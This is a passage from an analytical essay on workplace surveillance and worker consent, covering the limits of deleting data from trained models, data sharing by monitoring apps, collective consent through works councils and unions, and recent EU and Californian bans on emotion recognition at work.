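A worker can stop giving her employer new data, but she may not be able to recover what she has already given. In 2015, the US government's personnel office admitted that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people, many of them current or former federal employees. The office could offer them credit monitoring but had no way to replace their fingerprints. A stolen template, which is a digital record of a print's features, is usually less useful to a thief than a picture of the print, though researchers have reconstructed usable prints from some templates.

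Training a model on employees' data also makes each person's influence hard to remove. The software gives the model an example, measures the error in its prediction, and slightly adjusts a very large number of internal values to reduce the error. After millions of examples, each value reflects a little of almost everyone's data, so there is no entry for one employee that an engineer could delete. The only sure way to remove her influence is to retrain the model without her data, which can cost many millions of dollars if the model is large.

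Cheaper methods have limits. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019 that developers split the data into portions and train a separate model on each, so that they need to retrain only one after a deletion request. Developers have to plan for this from the start, and the combined system may be less accurate. Other methods are meant to make a finished model "forget" data. In a 2024 experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that language models treated this way still retained about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average. After routine compression, the figure rose to about 83%.

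How much this matters depends on what the worker objects to. If she fears exposure, deleting the original recordings may be enough, because a model that has learned from her how to open a dropdown menu probably reveals nothing about her. But if she objects to helping build a system that could replace her, deleting the recordings doesn't help, because the model keeps what it learned. Even under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses unlawful.

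Regulators can sometimes make a company delete a model built from people's data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. An individual employee has no realistic way to force that result, and Meta's staff couldn't say whether there was a model to delete.

### People who never agreed

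When a Meta employee opened an email in an approved app, the tool could capture words that someone else had written, such as a colleague, a customer or a relative. Katelin Cruz's complaint about the AI meeting assistant raises the same problem. A headset that detects whether a cashier says "please" may also pick up the customer's voice.

Monitoring employees at home can also record the people they live with. In 2021 journalists obtained a contract in which the call-centre company Teleperformance asked staff in Colombia who worked from home to accept cameras in their homes and the storage of data about family members, including children. A worker has no authority to consent for her husband or flatmate. She can perhaps consent for her small child, but parental authority exists to serve the child's interests, not her employer's.

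Manson and O'Neill's account of consent as a waiver explains why. A worker can release her employer from obligations it owes to her, but not from those it owes to others. Even if her consent is free and well informed, it may still leave the recording of her flatmate unjustified. The problem predates AI, since any office camera films visitors, but software that transcribes speech and recognises faces makes people in the background much easier to identify and search for.

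### Where nine monitoring apps sent data

Workers don't know some things because the supplier hasn't told them, not because the information is unpredictable or technically obscure. Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data*, tested nine widely used products, including Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2, Deputy and When I Work. According to Northeastern University, where some of them work, the researchers signed up as an employer, set up the software for workers, logged in as an employee, and captured everything that the websites and mobile apps sent to outside companies.

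| What the researchers looked for | Apps | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying data, such as names, emails and company names, sent to outsiders | 9 of 9 | 121 separate instances, with recipients including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising firm AppLovin |
| Online activity, such as IP addresses and pages visited, sent to outsiders | 9 of 9 | 145 web domains in total, and between 14 and 54 for each product |
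| Ability to track precise location at any time | 3 of 9 | Works with the app in the background, and potentially after the worker has clocked out |
| Ability to require motion sensor data before a worker can clock in | 3 of 9 | Readings from the phone's accelerometer or gyroscope |
| Outside recipients named in public documents | 2 of 9 | Both lists left out recipients that the tests detected |

Companies offer services that match email addresses to names, home addresses and phone numbers, so an advertiser or data broker could use a worker's email address to add her employer to a profile it already holds. Activity data could also show when she is on shift.

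The university's announcement refers to "hundreds" of data brokers and technology companies, but the researchers counted 145 domains, and one company can own several. Some recipients process payments or run customer support rather than advertise or broker data. The researchers observed what the products sent, but not what the recipients did with it. Only 45 of the 121 instances involved non-managers' data, because the software also shared managers' details.

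Deputy objected that the researchers had confused ordinary marketing cookies on its public website with its secure employee application. In Techyes' *Bossware employer surveillance*, Stephanie Nguyen replies that the researchers followed a worker's path from the login button onwards, and that the application sent out names and emails whenever anyone used it. Deputy's objection may explain some of the 104 cases of sharing the team recorded in web browsers, but it can't easily explain the 39 cases in mobile apps.

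The motion sensor setting is the most relevant to consent. A phone may ask the worker to allow access, but if she declines, she can't clock in. Her employer may also not know where the supplier sends her data, in which case he couldn't tell her, however honest he was.

### Would better notices solve this?

Uncertainty alone can't invalidate a worker's consent, because people can knowingly accept a risk, as patients do when they consent to operations. But a surgeon can usually say how often an operation goes wrong, and the operation ends. Stored keystrokes are more like stored tissue, because both can be put to later uses. The CIOMS research guidelines let tissue donors give broad consent to studies that nobody has yet planned, provided an ethics committee checks each study against what the donors agreed to. Employers who store keystrokes rarely have anyone to check new uses against what workers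 agreed to.

Better disclosure would fix many of the problems the nine-app study found, because a supplier knows which companies receive its data and could list them. The researchers, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, want policymakers to move beyond "notice and consent" and ban the sale or sharing of worker data. Their evidence doesn't quite establish that disclosure fails, because seven of the nine suppliers had named no recipients. Still, few workers could do much with a list of 54 domains, and no list can include conclusions that software cannot yet draw from the data.

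Layered notices make long lists easier to use. The worker first sees a few sentences about the main points and can open the details. For MCI, the top layer might have read, "We record your typing, clicks and some of your screen to train AI. We won't use this to assess you." Most people would understand that, but it would have left out that colleagues might be able to read the results, and employees would have had to take the second sentence on trust. Unlike a form, a notice at the moment of recording, such as a light on a camera, can also warn the flatmate.

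Asking workers again before each new use of their data is the best answer to purpose drift. Under this rule, if Meta had wanted to use activity data to choose whom to lay off, it would have had to say so, and hardly anyone would have agreed. But renewed consent works only if the employer recognises and admits that a use is new, and if workers read the tenth request as carefully as the first. Some of the Amellio participants doubted that workers would. Asking again is also too late once a model has learned from the data, so the employer would have to ask before training starts and keep each person's recordings separate until then.

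A worker's consent also doesn't protect people who haven't agreed to be monitored. If Meta brings MCI back as an optional programme, an employee who declines will keep her own computer out of it, but the tool may still capture messages she sends to a colleague who accepted.

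## Can workers consent together?

If one employee's consent can expose her colleagues' messages, it may be better for the workforce to decide together. A union or an elected staff committee would accept or reject the monitoring for everyone. Supporters of this idea think such a body can consent freely where an individual can't, because it can refuse or bargain, and the employer can't easily dismiss everyone it represents.

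### Why a group can refuse

In the invented warehouse with 100 packers, a packer who refused the scanner alone would lose about $6,400. If they refuse together, the company can't fire them all without closing the warehouse for weeks, so the threat that produced 95 signatures is much weaker.

The company would also learn more from a vote than it did from the signatures. Suppose it offered the packers all of the $20,000 it expected the scanner to save, or $200 each. The 70 packers who dislike the scanner would still vote no, because each of them wants at least $400.

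Having a representative also eases the social pressures on individuals. Negotiators are expected to say no sometimes, so they are less likely to feel the embarrassment that may have led students to hand over their phones. A supervisor can't tell from a union's refusal which packers objected, so he has less reason to suspect any one of them. A union can also hire an expert to find out where the fingerprint templates go, which few packers could do alone.

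### Co-determination in Germany

German law has given staff representatives a say over monitoring since 1972. Employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council, which is legally separate from any union and can't call a strike. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination, which means the employer needs its agreement to introduce or use technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance.

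The rule covers more than its wording suggests, because the courts apply it to devices that can monitor employees even if the employer doesn't intend to use them that way. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court applied the rule to an ordinary Excel spreadsheet that an employer used to record attendance. In 2004 it held that an employer had to involve its works council before sending staff to a customer whose entrance required a fingerprint. In Germany, Reginald Clay, the truck driver who had to scan his finger at Union Pacific's sites, might have had a council negotiating for him. But in 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court found that a company could let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts without the council's agreement, because the company received no data about their use.

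If the employer goes ahead without agreement, the council can ask a court to stop it. If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and together they choose a neutral chair, often a labour judge. If they can't agree on one, a court chooses. The chair votes only if a first vote without them produces no majority. The committee's decision replaces the agreement, although a labour court can overturn it if the committee has exceeded its discretion. The employer pays for the procedure.

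A works council therefore has no absolute veto. If the committee approves a fingerprint clock over the council's objection, nobody has consented on the packers' behalf, but the employer has had to justify the clock to an outsider before switching it on. In that respect, the procedure resembles an ethics committee's review of a study more than a patient's consent.

### What a works agreement can't permit

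German employers have often relied on works agreements as the legal basis for using staff data. Article 88 of the GDPR allows this because its provision for collective agreements includes works agreements. According to *European Court of Justice*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, German labour courts had largely given employers and works councils some leeway in deciding how far they could depart from the GDPR's general requirements.

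The Court of Justice of the European Union ended that leeway in *MK v K GmbH* (2024). A German company had moved staff data to Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, on its parent company's server in the United States. In July 2017 the works council agreed to a trial and to a short list of data the company could transfer, such as names, start dates and work phone numbers. The council's chairman claimed that the company had also sent his pay details, tax number, nationality and marital status. He argued that it could have tested the system with dummy data.

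The Court of Justice held that a works agreement must satisfy Article 88 and the GDPR's general rules, including the rule that any use of personal data must be necessary, and that national courts may fully review this necessity. The Court accepted that employers and works councils usually know their workplace well, but it did not want them to weaken workers' protection through compromises based on "economic or practical considerations". A national court must disregard any clause that falls below the GDPR's standard.

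This limits what a works council can trade. If a PIN would work just as well as fingerprints, the council can't make compulsory scanning lawful by accepting a pay rise in return. Some packers would prefer the money, and the rule prevents them from making that trade. But it protects a packer who dislikes the scanner from colleagues who would accept it for a few hundred dollars. It also makes the employer's power matter less, because a council that gives in to pressure can't sign away the legal minimum.

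In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the chairman €200 because the company had sent data beyond what the agreement allowed. The sum was small, but the council's list had given him a clear limit that he could enforce himself.

### How Illinois union members lost access to court

American courts give a union's agreement much more weight. The Illinois biometric privacy law lets a worker's "legally authorized representative" sign the release for her. In the Seventh Circuit's *Miller v. Southwest Airlines Co* (2019), employees of Southwest and United complained that the airlines had introduced fingerprint clocks without proper consent. The airlines replied that the unions had consented, and the court held that an adjustment board, which settles labour disputes in the railway and airline industries, had to decide whether that was true.

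The same court extended this reasoning to other unionised private employers in *Fernandez v. Kerry, Inc.* (2021). Kerry had required workers to clock in with their fingerprints since 2011, and five former employees sued. The judges reasoned that the union was the workers' agent, so the workers could not insist that management deal with them directly. An arbitrator would have to decide whether the union had agreed to the fingerprinting.

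The employer doesn't have to show that anyone discussed fingerprints with the union. Kerry pointed to a management-rights clause, a common contract term that leaves certain decisions to the employer. In *Walton v. Roosevelt University* (2023), a case about hand scanning, the Illinois Supreme Court followed the federal judges. According to Justia Verdict's *Illinois High Court Holds State Privacy Act Claims Are Preempted* (2023), the clause gave the university the exclusive right to "direct the employees". The judges held only that an arbitrator should decide whether the union had consented by accepting these words.

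In practice, an arbitrator may never hear the dispute. The workers' lawyer in *Fernandez* told the court that the contracts did not let workers demand arbitration if the union didn't want it, and the union had not asked for it. The five workers therefore had neither a court nor an arbitrator to hear their claims. They had not accused the union of failing in its duty to represent them fairly, and such a claim is hard to win because a worker must show that the union acted arbitrarily, discriminatorily or in bad faith. A non-union worker who had not given a release could have sued for damages over the same kind of scan. *Illinois Supreme Court Holds Federal Labor Law Preempts BIPA Claims* (Karasik, Zmick and Mincer, 2023) calls the *Walton* ruling a rare win for companies facing class actions under the Illinois law.

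There is a good reason to let only the union negotiate about the clock. If the employer could approach workers one at a time, it could enrol the willing ones first and then treat the rest as suspicious. But this is a weaker reason to keep workers out of court when they say nobody asked the union either. According to Justia Verdict, unions may have no authority under most state employment laws to waive workers' individual rights. For discrimination claims, the US Supreme Court held in *Wright v. Universal Maritime* (1998) that a union can give up its members' right to go to court only in "clear and unmistakable" terms. A clause about directing employees would hardly meet that standard. Collective agreements and individual lawsuits can coexist, as in the German case, where the chairman of the council that signed the agreement could still sue over it.

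AI makes vague clauses more dangerous because an employer can cite an old clause when it introduces a new tool. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Southwest Escapes Privacy Claims Over Fingerprint* reports that Southwest's ramp supervisors later raised a similar problem. The judge accepted that their contract might not have authorised the union to give "once-and-for-all consents", but sent that argument to an adjustment board too.

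American unions also have less power than German works councils when talks fail. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, held that an employer had to bargain with a union over hidden cameras. But once bargaining reaches a deadlock, the employer can usually impose its final offer. The union can strike, but it can't take the dispute to a neutral committee unless its contract provides for one.

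### Consultation or bargaining?

A duty to consult is weaker than either system, because the employer has to listen to workers but still makes the decision. The British government is considering such a duty. TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees* reports that the Department for Business and Trade held a public consultation on workplace monitoring, which closed on 30 September 2026. The consultation covered biometric surveillance, keystroke logging, productivity scoring and algorithmic management. The department asked whether existing rules were adequate or whether employers needed non-binding guidance, a formal code of practice or new legislation.

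TechRadar also writes that employers may have to "ask permission", which would be a much stronger duty than consulting. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised something between the two in its plan for workers' rights: "consultation and negotiation, with a view to agreement", with unions or elected staff representatives. Under that rule, an employer would have to try to reach agreement but could presumably go ahead without it. TechRadar itself prefers non-binding guidance, because larger employers already have to follow several sets of rules.

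Aloisi and De Stefano argue that consultation often comes too late. If workers hear about a system shortly before it is installed, the employer has already chosen the supplier and probably signed a contract, so staff can influence little more than the training. They want collective bargaining to cover whether the employer introduces a system and how it is designed. They add that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. A union can bargain over the targets, but an individual consent form only lets a worker decide whether to give up her data.

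However, early consultation can influence a system's design. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) describes a laboratory experiment that the OECD ran with workers in three German manufacturing firms. The participants used a simulated algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how the system should be designed, and agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

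Aloisi and De Stefano present the result more strongly, writing that consultation preserved the productivity gains while improving job quality. But the main finding concerns participants' opinions of the agreed design, not a factory's output after installing it. The firms also had works councils, so their managers knew they would need the council's agreement in practice. Managers who only have to consult might concede less. Milanez calls for larger studies in other industries and countries.

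In the OECD's survey of managers, 63% of firms said they already consult, but according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, they mainly consulted managers. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD, so it has an interest in pointing this out, but a manager can hardly consent for the people the software will score.

Bargaining doesn't guarantee much influence either. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that about 38% of American union members surveyed said their contract had at least one term on these tools. The most common terms only require employers to tell workers about the tools. Some unions have won more. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* (2026) describes an agreement that gives unionised health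 workers a say in decisions about AI, though this doesn't necessarily mean they can refuse its use.

### Workers without a representative

Most workers have no collective body that could refuse monitoring on their behalf. Collective agreements now cover 34% of workers, down from 47% in the 1980s, according to OECD data cited in *Europe Cannot Rebuild Collective Bargaining Until It Rethinks Employer Representation* (Seghezzi, 2026). In the United States, about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. In Germany, works councils cover roughly two in five private-sector employees, but small firms seldom have one. The freelancers who train chatbots on Outlier usually have neither a union nor a works council.

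Monitoring can also stop workers from forming a union. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how American employers use digital technology to suppress organising. An employer that can see who is talking to the organisers can defeat the union before it can object to the monitoring software.

Representatives may also be too weak to refuse. Few works council members can judge how an AI model works, so since 2021 German councils have had a right to an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when they assess AI. Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, argues that works councils are doing their best but will need standards set above company level. Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, describes a workplace where knowledge about the work became centralised and workers lost power, although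 managers did not set out to build a surveillance system. A council that looks only for surveillance could miss this loss of power.

Representatives can be corrupt, too. In 2008 a German court sentenced Klaus Volkert, the former head of Volkswagen's works council, to prison over a scandal in which the company had secretly paid him nearly €2 million in bonuses. Such cases are rare, but representatives can go along with management without being bribed. One who meets the same managers every week may accept cameras to get a better deal on pay.

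### When the majority says yes

Even an honest and capable union can agree to something that some members strongly oppose. Suppose the warehouse scanner would save $60,000, and the company offers every packer $450 to accept it. The 30 who like the scanner and the 40 who would accept it for $400 vote yes, so the offer passes by 70 votes to 30. But 25 of the outvoted packers wanted $3,000 each, and the other five wanted $10,000 each. Together they would need another $111,500 to be as well off as before.

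Unions regularly make trade-offs like this about wages and shifts. A fingerprint is different because it is part of someone's body, and nobody thinks colleagues could vote to enrol a worker in a drug trial. Some of the 30 may also have voted against having a union, or joined the company after the vote. Those workers would not have authorised the scan in Faden and Beauchamp's sense.

A collective agreement is therefore more like a law than like consent. Elizabeth Anderson objected to private government because workers have no say in the rules they live under. A fair vote gives them a say, and this can make a rule legitimate even for those who voted against it. Voting is a good way to decide on measures that affect everyone, such as how closely software may time work or whether to put a camera over the gate. But the warehouse can easily give 30 people a PIN, so the majority doesn't need to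 decide whether those 30 have their fingers scanned. A union could bargain for the scanner and insist that each member remain free to refuse it.

### Do vetoes slow useful tools?

Employers object that a veto delays tools that would help everyone, and the German spreadsheet case is a fair example. A company that needs permission to record attendance in Excel may put off buying better software. Delay matters more for a tool such as a drowsiness alarm, because other drivers bear part of the risk if a works council spends a year negotiating over it.

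But co-determination doesn't seem to have kept German firms from using such software. According to Stan, 78% of the German firms in the OECD survey use at least one of the 15 kinds of tool, the same share as in Spain and slightly more than in Italy. The figures don't show how long the firms had to wait or which tools they gave up. A simple remedy for urgent cases would be to give the conciliation committee a short deadline and let the alarm run in the meantime, as long as it sends nothing to the fleet manager.

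## Which monitoring should be banned even if workers agree?

Some monitoring should be unlawful even if a worker or her union agrees to it. The case for a ban is strongest for tools that infer workers' emotions, health or union sympathies, and for recording in places such as bathrooms. The European Union and California have recently banned several of these practices, with no exception for workers who consent. The case for banning fingerprint clocks is weaker, because a packer who objects can be given a badge or a PIN while her colleagues keep using the scanner.

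### Rights that nobody can sign away

A non-waivable right stays in force even if the person it protects agrees to give it up. The minimum wage is a familiar example. Suppose the minimum is $15 an hour and a packer offers to work for $12 because she badly needs the job. If the law let her, the warehouse could hand the same waiver to every applicant and hire only those who signed. Safety rules work the same way. A roofer can't release his employer from the duty to provide a harness, because other employers would soon ask their roofers for the same release.

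Such a rule applies even when a worker sincerely doesn't want its protection. In *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985), people who worked in a religious group's businesses for food and lodging insisted they wanted no wages. The US Supreme Court applied the wage law anyway, and didn't have to find that anyone had pressured them. It reasoned that employers could otherwise use their bargaining power to get the same statement from other workers, and that unpaid labour would push down wages at competing firms.

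The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, applied the idea to privacy in a 1997 code of practice. Clause 5.13 reads, "Workers may not waive their privacy rights." In its commentary, *Collection of personal data*, the ILO bases this on workers' dependence on their jobs and the fundamental nature of privacy, though it accepts that privacy must be balanced against other public interests. Roth (1998) points out in *The International Labour Office code of practice* that the code isn't binding and that the clause presupposes that workers have privacy rights. The clause can't mean that workers may never agree to anything, because the code itself relies on consent in places, for example when an employer wants to ask someone else about a worker.

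A law can make a right non-waivable by protecting the worker's choice, so that a packer may use the scanner today but can't sign away her right to return to a badge. It can also remove the choice, as the minimum wage does. American law already removes it for lie detector tests. Since 1988 a federal statute has barred most private employers from asking staff or applicants to take them, and workers can't waive this protection except to settle a claim. The ILO code also opposes lie detectors. Emotion recognition closely resembles lie detection, since both use measurements of the body to draw doubtful conclusions about the mind.

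### Three recent bans

The newest laws all remove the choice, but they cover different people and different tools.

| | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | EU Platform Work Directive, Article 7 | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Anyone at work, including contractors and job applicants | People who work through digital platforms, whether or not they are employees | Employees of private and public employers |
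| Banned practice | Using AI to infer emotions from biometric data | Six uses of personal data, including any data on emotional or psychological state | Using AI tools to infer emotional state or collect neural data |
| Exceptions | Medical or safety reasons | None in the article | Some aerospace and defence work, and possibly safety |
| Exception for consent | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €20 million or 4% of turnover | $500 per violation |
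| Start | 2 February 2025 | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### Emotions under the AI Act

The AI Act bans selling emotion recognition systems for use in workplaces and schools, as well as using them there. The workplace ban was added after the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

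In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets "emotions" and "workplace" broadly. Under them, a call centre may not use webcams or voice analysis to track its agents' anger, though it may analyse customers' anger to help agents cope with difficult calls. It may also use emotion recognition to train agents, as long as the results don't reach personnel managers or affect anyone's assessment or promotion. The guidelines aren't binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

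The safety and medical exceptions are narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that "safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use that exception to prevent theft or fraud. The medical exception doesn't cover general wellbeing. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) points out that a tool that looks for burnout or depression among staff is still unlawful. An app like the fictional Amellio would therefore be illegal in the EU if it inferred workers' moods from a wearable sensor and reported them to the employer, even with carefully obtained consent.

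Drowsiness alarms need no exception because the Act does not count physical states such as fatigue and pain as emotions. An employer may still use a camera that tracks a driver's eyelids for signs of drowsiness, subject to the GDPR.

### How well software reads emotions

The AI Act's recitals justify the ban on emotion recognition at work partly by doubts about whether the technology works. The best-known evidence is a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, which the Commission cites. It found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. A camera system that classifies scowls as anger would miss most angry cashiers and flag some who were concentrating on counting change.

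Commercial software has also done poorly in tests. In 2020, Damien Dupré and colleagues tested eight programs on 937 videos of people showing one of six emotions. The programs named the right emotion between 48% and 62% of the time, which is well above chance but far too low for a decision about someone's job. They did worse with spontaneous expressions than with posed ones.

Today's models are probably much better at naming the emotion an observer would see. But researchers usually score these models against observers' labels or the emotion they tried to provoke, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove a model can detect what someone feels. The problem is worse at work, where a cashier may smile because her job requires it.

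Unreliability is a good reason for a ban now but may not be a lasting one. If the software improves, the privacy objection will become stronger, because a manager could use an accurate tool to learn that the cashier who smiles at him all day dislikes him.

### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and taxi drivers. Under Article 7, which EUR-Lex publishes in full, a platform may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

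- process data on a person's emotional or psychological state
- process data about private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union
- infer sensitive facts such as ethnicity, migration status, religion, disability, health, union membership or sexual orientation
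- identify someone by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's.

These rules apply from the start of recruitment. The last one allows a check that compares a worker's face only with data she provided earlier, if other law allows it, so it would probably not stop Outlier from matching freelancers' faces to their identity documents. But if Outlier's screen images capture private messages, the platform may be breaking the second rule.

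The directive is stricter about consent than the GDPR, under which an employer can at least try to prove that a worker agreed freely. Recital 39 states that platform workers' consent "cannot be assumed to be freely given", and that platforms should not process their data on that basis. This applies to all processing of their personal data, not only the six banned uses. Recitals guide courts and don't create rules of their own, but this one makes it hard for a platform to defend its monitoring with a signed consent form.

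Many workers can't yet use these protections. A directive requires governments to put its rules into national law, and until they do, a worker generally can't enforce those rules against a private company. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports that all but four member states missed the deadline. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

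### California's AB 1883

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bans employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict emotional states, or to collect neural data (measurements of activity in the brain or nerves). Unlike the AI Act's ban, it isn't limited to emotions inferred from biometric data, so it should also cover software that looks for resentment in employees' emails.

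The law's wording on safety is ambiguous. It doesn't prohibit an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could argue that "to ensure safety" exempts every safety tool, even one that infers emotions. On that reading, a shop could scan its cashiers for anger and say it wanted to prevent fights. Barnes & Thornburg (2026) read the clause more narrowly, as permitting tools for safety or other purposes only if they do neither of the things the law bans.

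The bill's history supports both readings. In April 2026 the text allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotions or collect neural data, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026). Legislators later dropped that condition, which supports the reading that favours employers. But the official summary of the final version no longer lists safety among the exemptions, as the summary of an intermediate version did, and that change supports the reading that favours workers.

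The difference matters for products such as SmartCap, which measures miners' brainwaves to detect fatigue. SmartCap collects neural data, so the narrow reading would probably ban it if it uses AI, even though it could prevent a fatal accident. A camera that tracks eyelids would probably be lawful on either reading, because it doesn't measure nerve activity and drowsiness isn't usually considered an emotion.

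AB 1883 began as a much broader bill. The first version restricted tools with facial, gait or emotion recognition, and barred employers from inferring characteristics such as religious belief or disability. The April version still limited facial recognition to unlocking devices and secure areas, and prohibited both gait-based inferences and inferences about protected activities such as organising. Business groups objected that a security camera can't turn itself off during a strike, and that studying how staff walk can help a company lay out a warehouse. Of these restrictions, the final law keeps only the one on emotion recognition. The law also no longer covers independent contractors.

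Enforcement is weaker too. Legislators removed the clause that let employees sue, so enforcement depends on the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor, although one provision still mentions employees recovering penalties. The maximum penalty of $500 is far below the AI Act's, which Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* puts at €35 million or 7% of turnover. Barnes & Thornburg note that the total could grow quickly if each employee or each use counts as a separate violation. Illinois judges split over a similar question in *Cothron*, and California's legislators have left it open.

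A companion law, AB 1331, bans employers from using surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). California had long prohibited employers from filming or recording staff there. Hardly anyone would argue that employees' consent makes a bathroom camera acceptable. But a ban on devices in bathrooms may not stop an employer from working out how long someone spent there. The Assembly committee cites documents in which Amazon counted bathroom visits as "time off task", using the scanners that warehouse staff carry.

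### What a ban costs

A ban overrides some free and informed choices. A call-centre agent with a naturally cheerful voice may want her tone scored because it would earn her a bonus, and Daniel Klein would presumably call it coercive to forbid this. The best reply is that her choice affects her colleagues. If the cheerful agents enrol first, managers will start to suspect that the others would score badly, as in Peppet's account of unravelling.

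The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem in 1973. Many ice hockey players went without helmets because wearing one alone would put them at a disadvantage, yet they might vote for a rule that made everyone wear one. A ban on tone scores can likewise give agents something that most of them want but can't get individually. This argument fails when one person's choice hardly affects anyone else. For example, an agent should be free to track her own moods on her own phone without her employer seeing the results.

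Bans can also block helpful tools, as the brainwave cap shows. Employers' groups in California worried about losing software that detects shouts for help or unsafe driving. Careful drafting can keep most of these tools legal, since a program can recognise a shout without inferring whether the person is frightened. An autistic agent could also keep software that helps them read customers' voices, because neither the AI Act's workplace ban nor AB 1883 stops an employer from analysing customers' emotions.

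Narrow definitions create the opposite problem by letting similar tools through. The Commission's guidelines allow a broadcaster to count how often its presenters smile, because this does not involve inferring happiness. A shop could presumably count its cashiers' smiles and discipline those who smile too little. Burger King's Patty, which detects "please" and "thank you", may escape the AI Act's ban for the same reason. The ban does not cover software that infers emotions only from written text, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks it is unclear whether the ban covers predictions of what someone intends to do, such as resign.

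There is some basis for distinguishing between detecting a smile and inferring happiness. An employer may reasonably ask cashiers to be polite, and a cashier can dispute a claim that she failed to greet a customer, but she can hardly disprove a claim that she felt contempt. Counting every smile for eight hours is still oppressive, and it needs limits even if a ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover it.

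### Where to draw the line

The case for a ban is strongest when the employer has no legitimate use for the result. Predicting who will join a union is the clearest example, because the employer gains mainly by obstructing a right workers already have. Employers also have no legitimate use for guesses about someone's religion, sexual orientation or pregnancy. California removed limits of this kind from AB 1883, although they were easier to justify than the bill's original restrictions on facial recognition. The EU's explicit list of prohibitions applies only to platforms, but warehouse employees should have the same protection.

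Employers should also be banned from using emotion scores to decide pay, discipline or promotion. They would lose little, because they can judge how a cashier treats customers without claiming to know how she feels. Recording in bathrooms, reading private conversations and tracking people off duty should also be banned by default, with a narrow exception for emergencies such as finding a missing lone worker.

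The rule for neural data should be more limited. A cap that reads a miner's brain activity and wakes him when he is tired helps him, but the same readings could show his employer how well he concentrates. The law could allow the alarm and forbid the employer to see or keep the readings.

These arguments don't justify banning fingerprint clocks, door scanners or eyelid cameras outright. Each can serve a legitimate purpose, and some workers prefer them. But workers shouldn't be able to sign away the right to use a badge instead of a fingerprint clock.

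## Which safeguards should an AI monitoring tool need?

A fingerprint clock or driver camera can be lawful and still be unnecessary, insecure or unfair, and a worker's consent doesn't fix any of those problems. Employers should therefore have to meet certain conditions whether or not workers consent. California and the EU have written some of these conditions into law, but most of the rules have not yet taken effect.

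| Rules | Start | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations on automated decisions | 1 January 2027, with risk assessments for new tools since 2026 | Risk assessment, advance notice, and a choice to opt out or appeal |
| California's SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | A person must corroborate discipline and dismissals based mainly on software |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk employment systems | 2 December 2027, after a postponement | Testing and documentation by makers, human oversight and notice by employers |
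| EU Quality Jobs Act | Not yet proposed | Planned protection from excessive monitoring |

### Before the employer buys anything

An employer should first write down a purpose narrow enough to test, such as stopping workers from clocking in for absent friends. "Improve performance" is too broad. The employer should then show that the problem exists and that the tool would reduce it. Consent forms let employers skip this step, even though signatures are not evidence that the problem exists.

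Proof of need matters most for tools meant to make people work harder. Molnar (2025), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Management at Work*, a report for Ontario's privacy commissioner, cites research that a disproportionate share of workplace monitoring aims to control workers and raise productivity. Yet in 2022, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance on average. They did find a small increase in stress. Some tools may still work in some jobs, so an employer could run a trial and drop the tool if performance doesn't improve.

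The employer should next write an impact assessment that lists the data collected, the people who will see it, the ways the tool could harm workers, and the alternatives the employer rejected. Workers can't find this out for themselves, so the assessment gives them some of the information they would otherwise lack when they consent.

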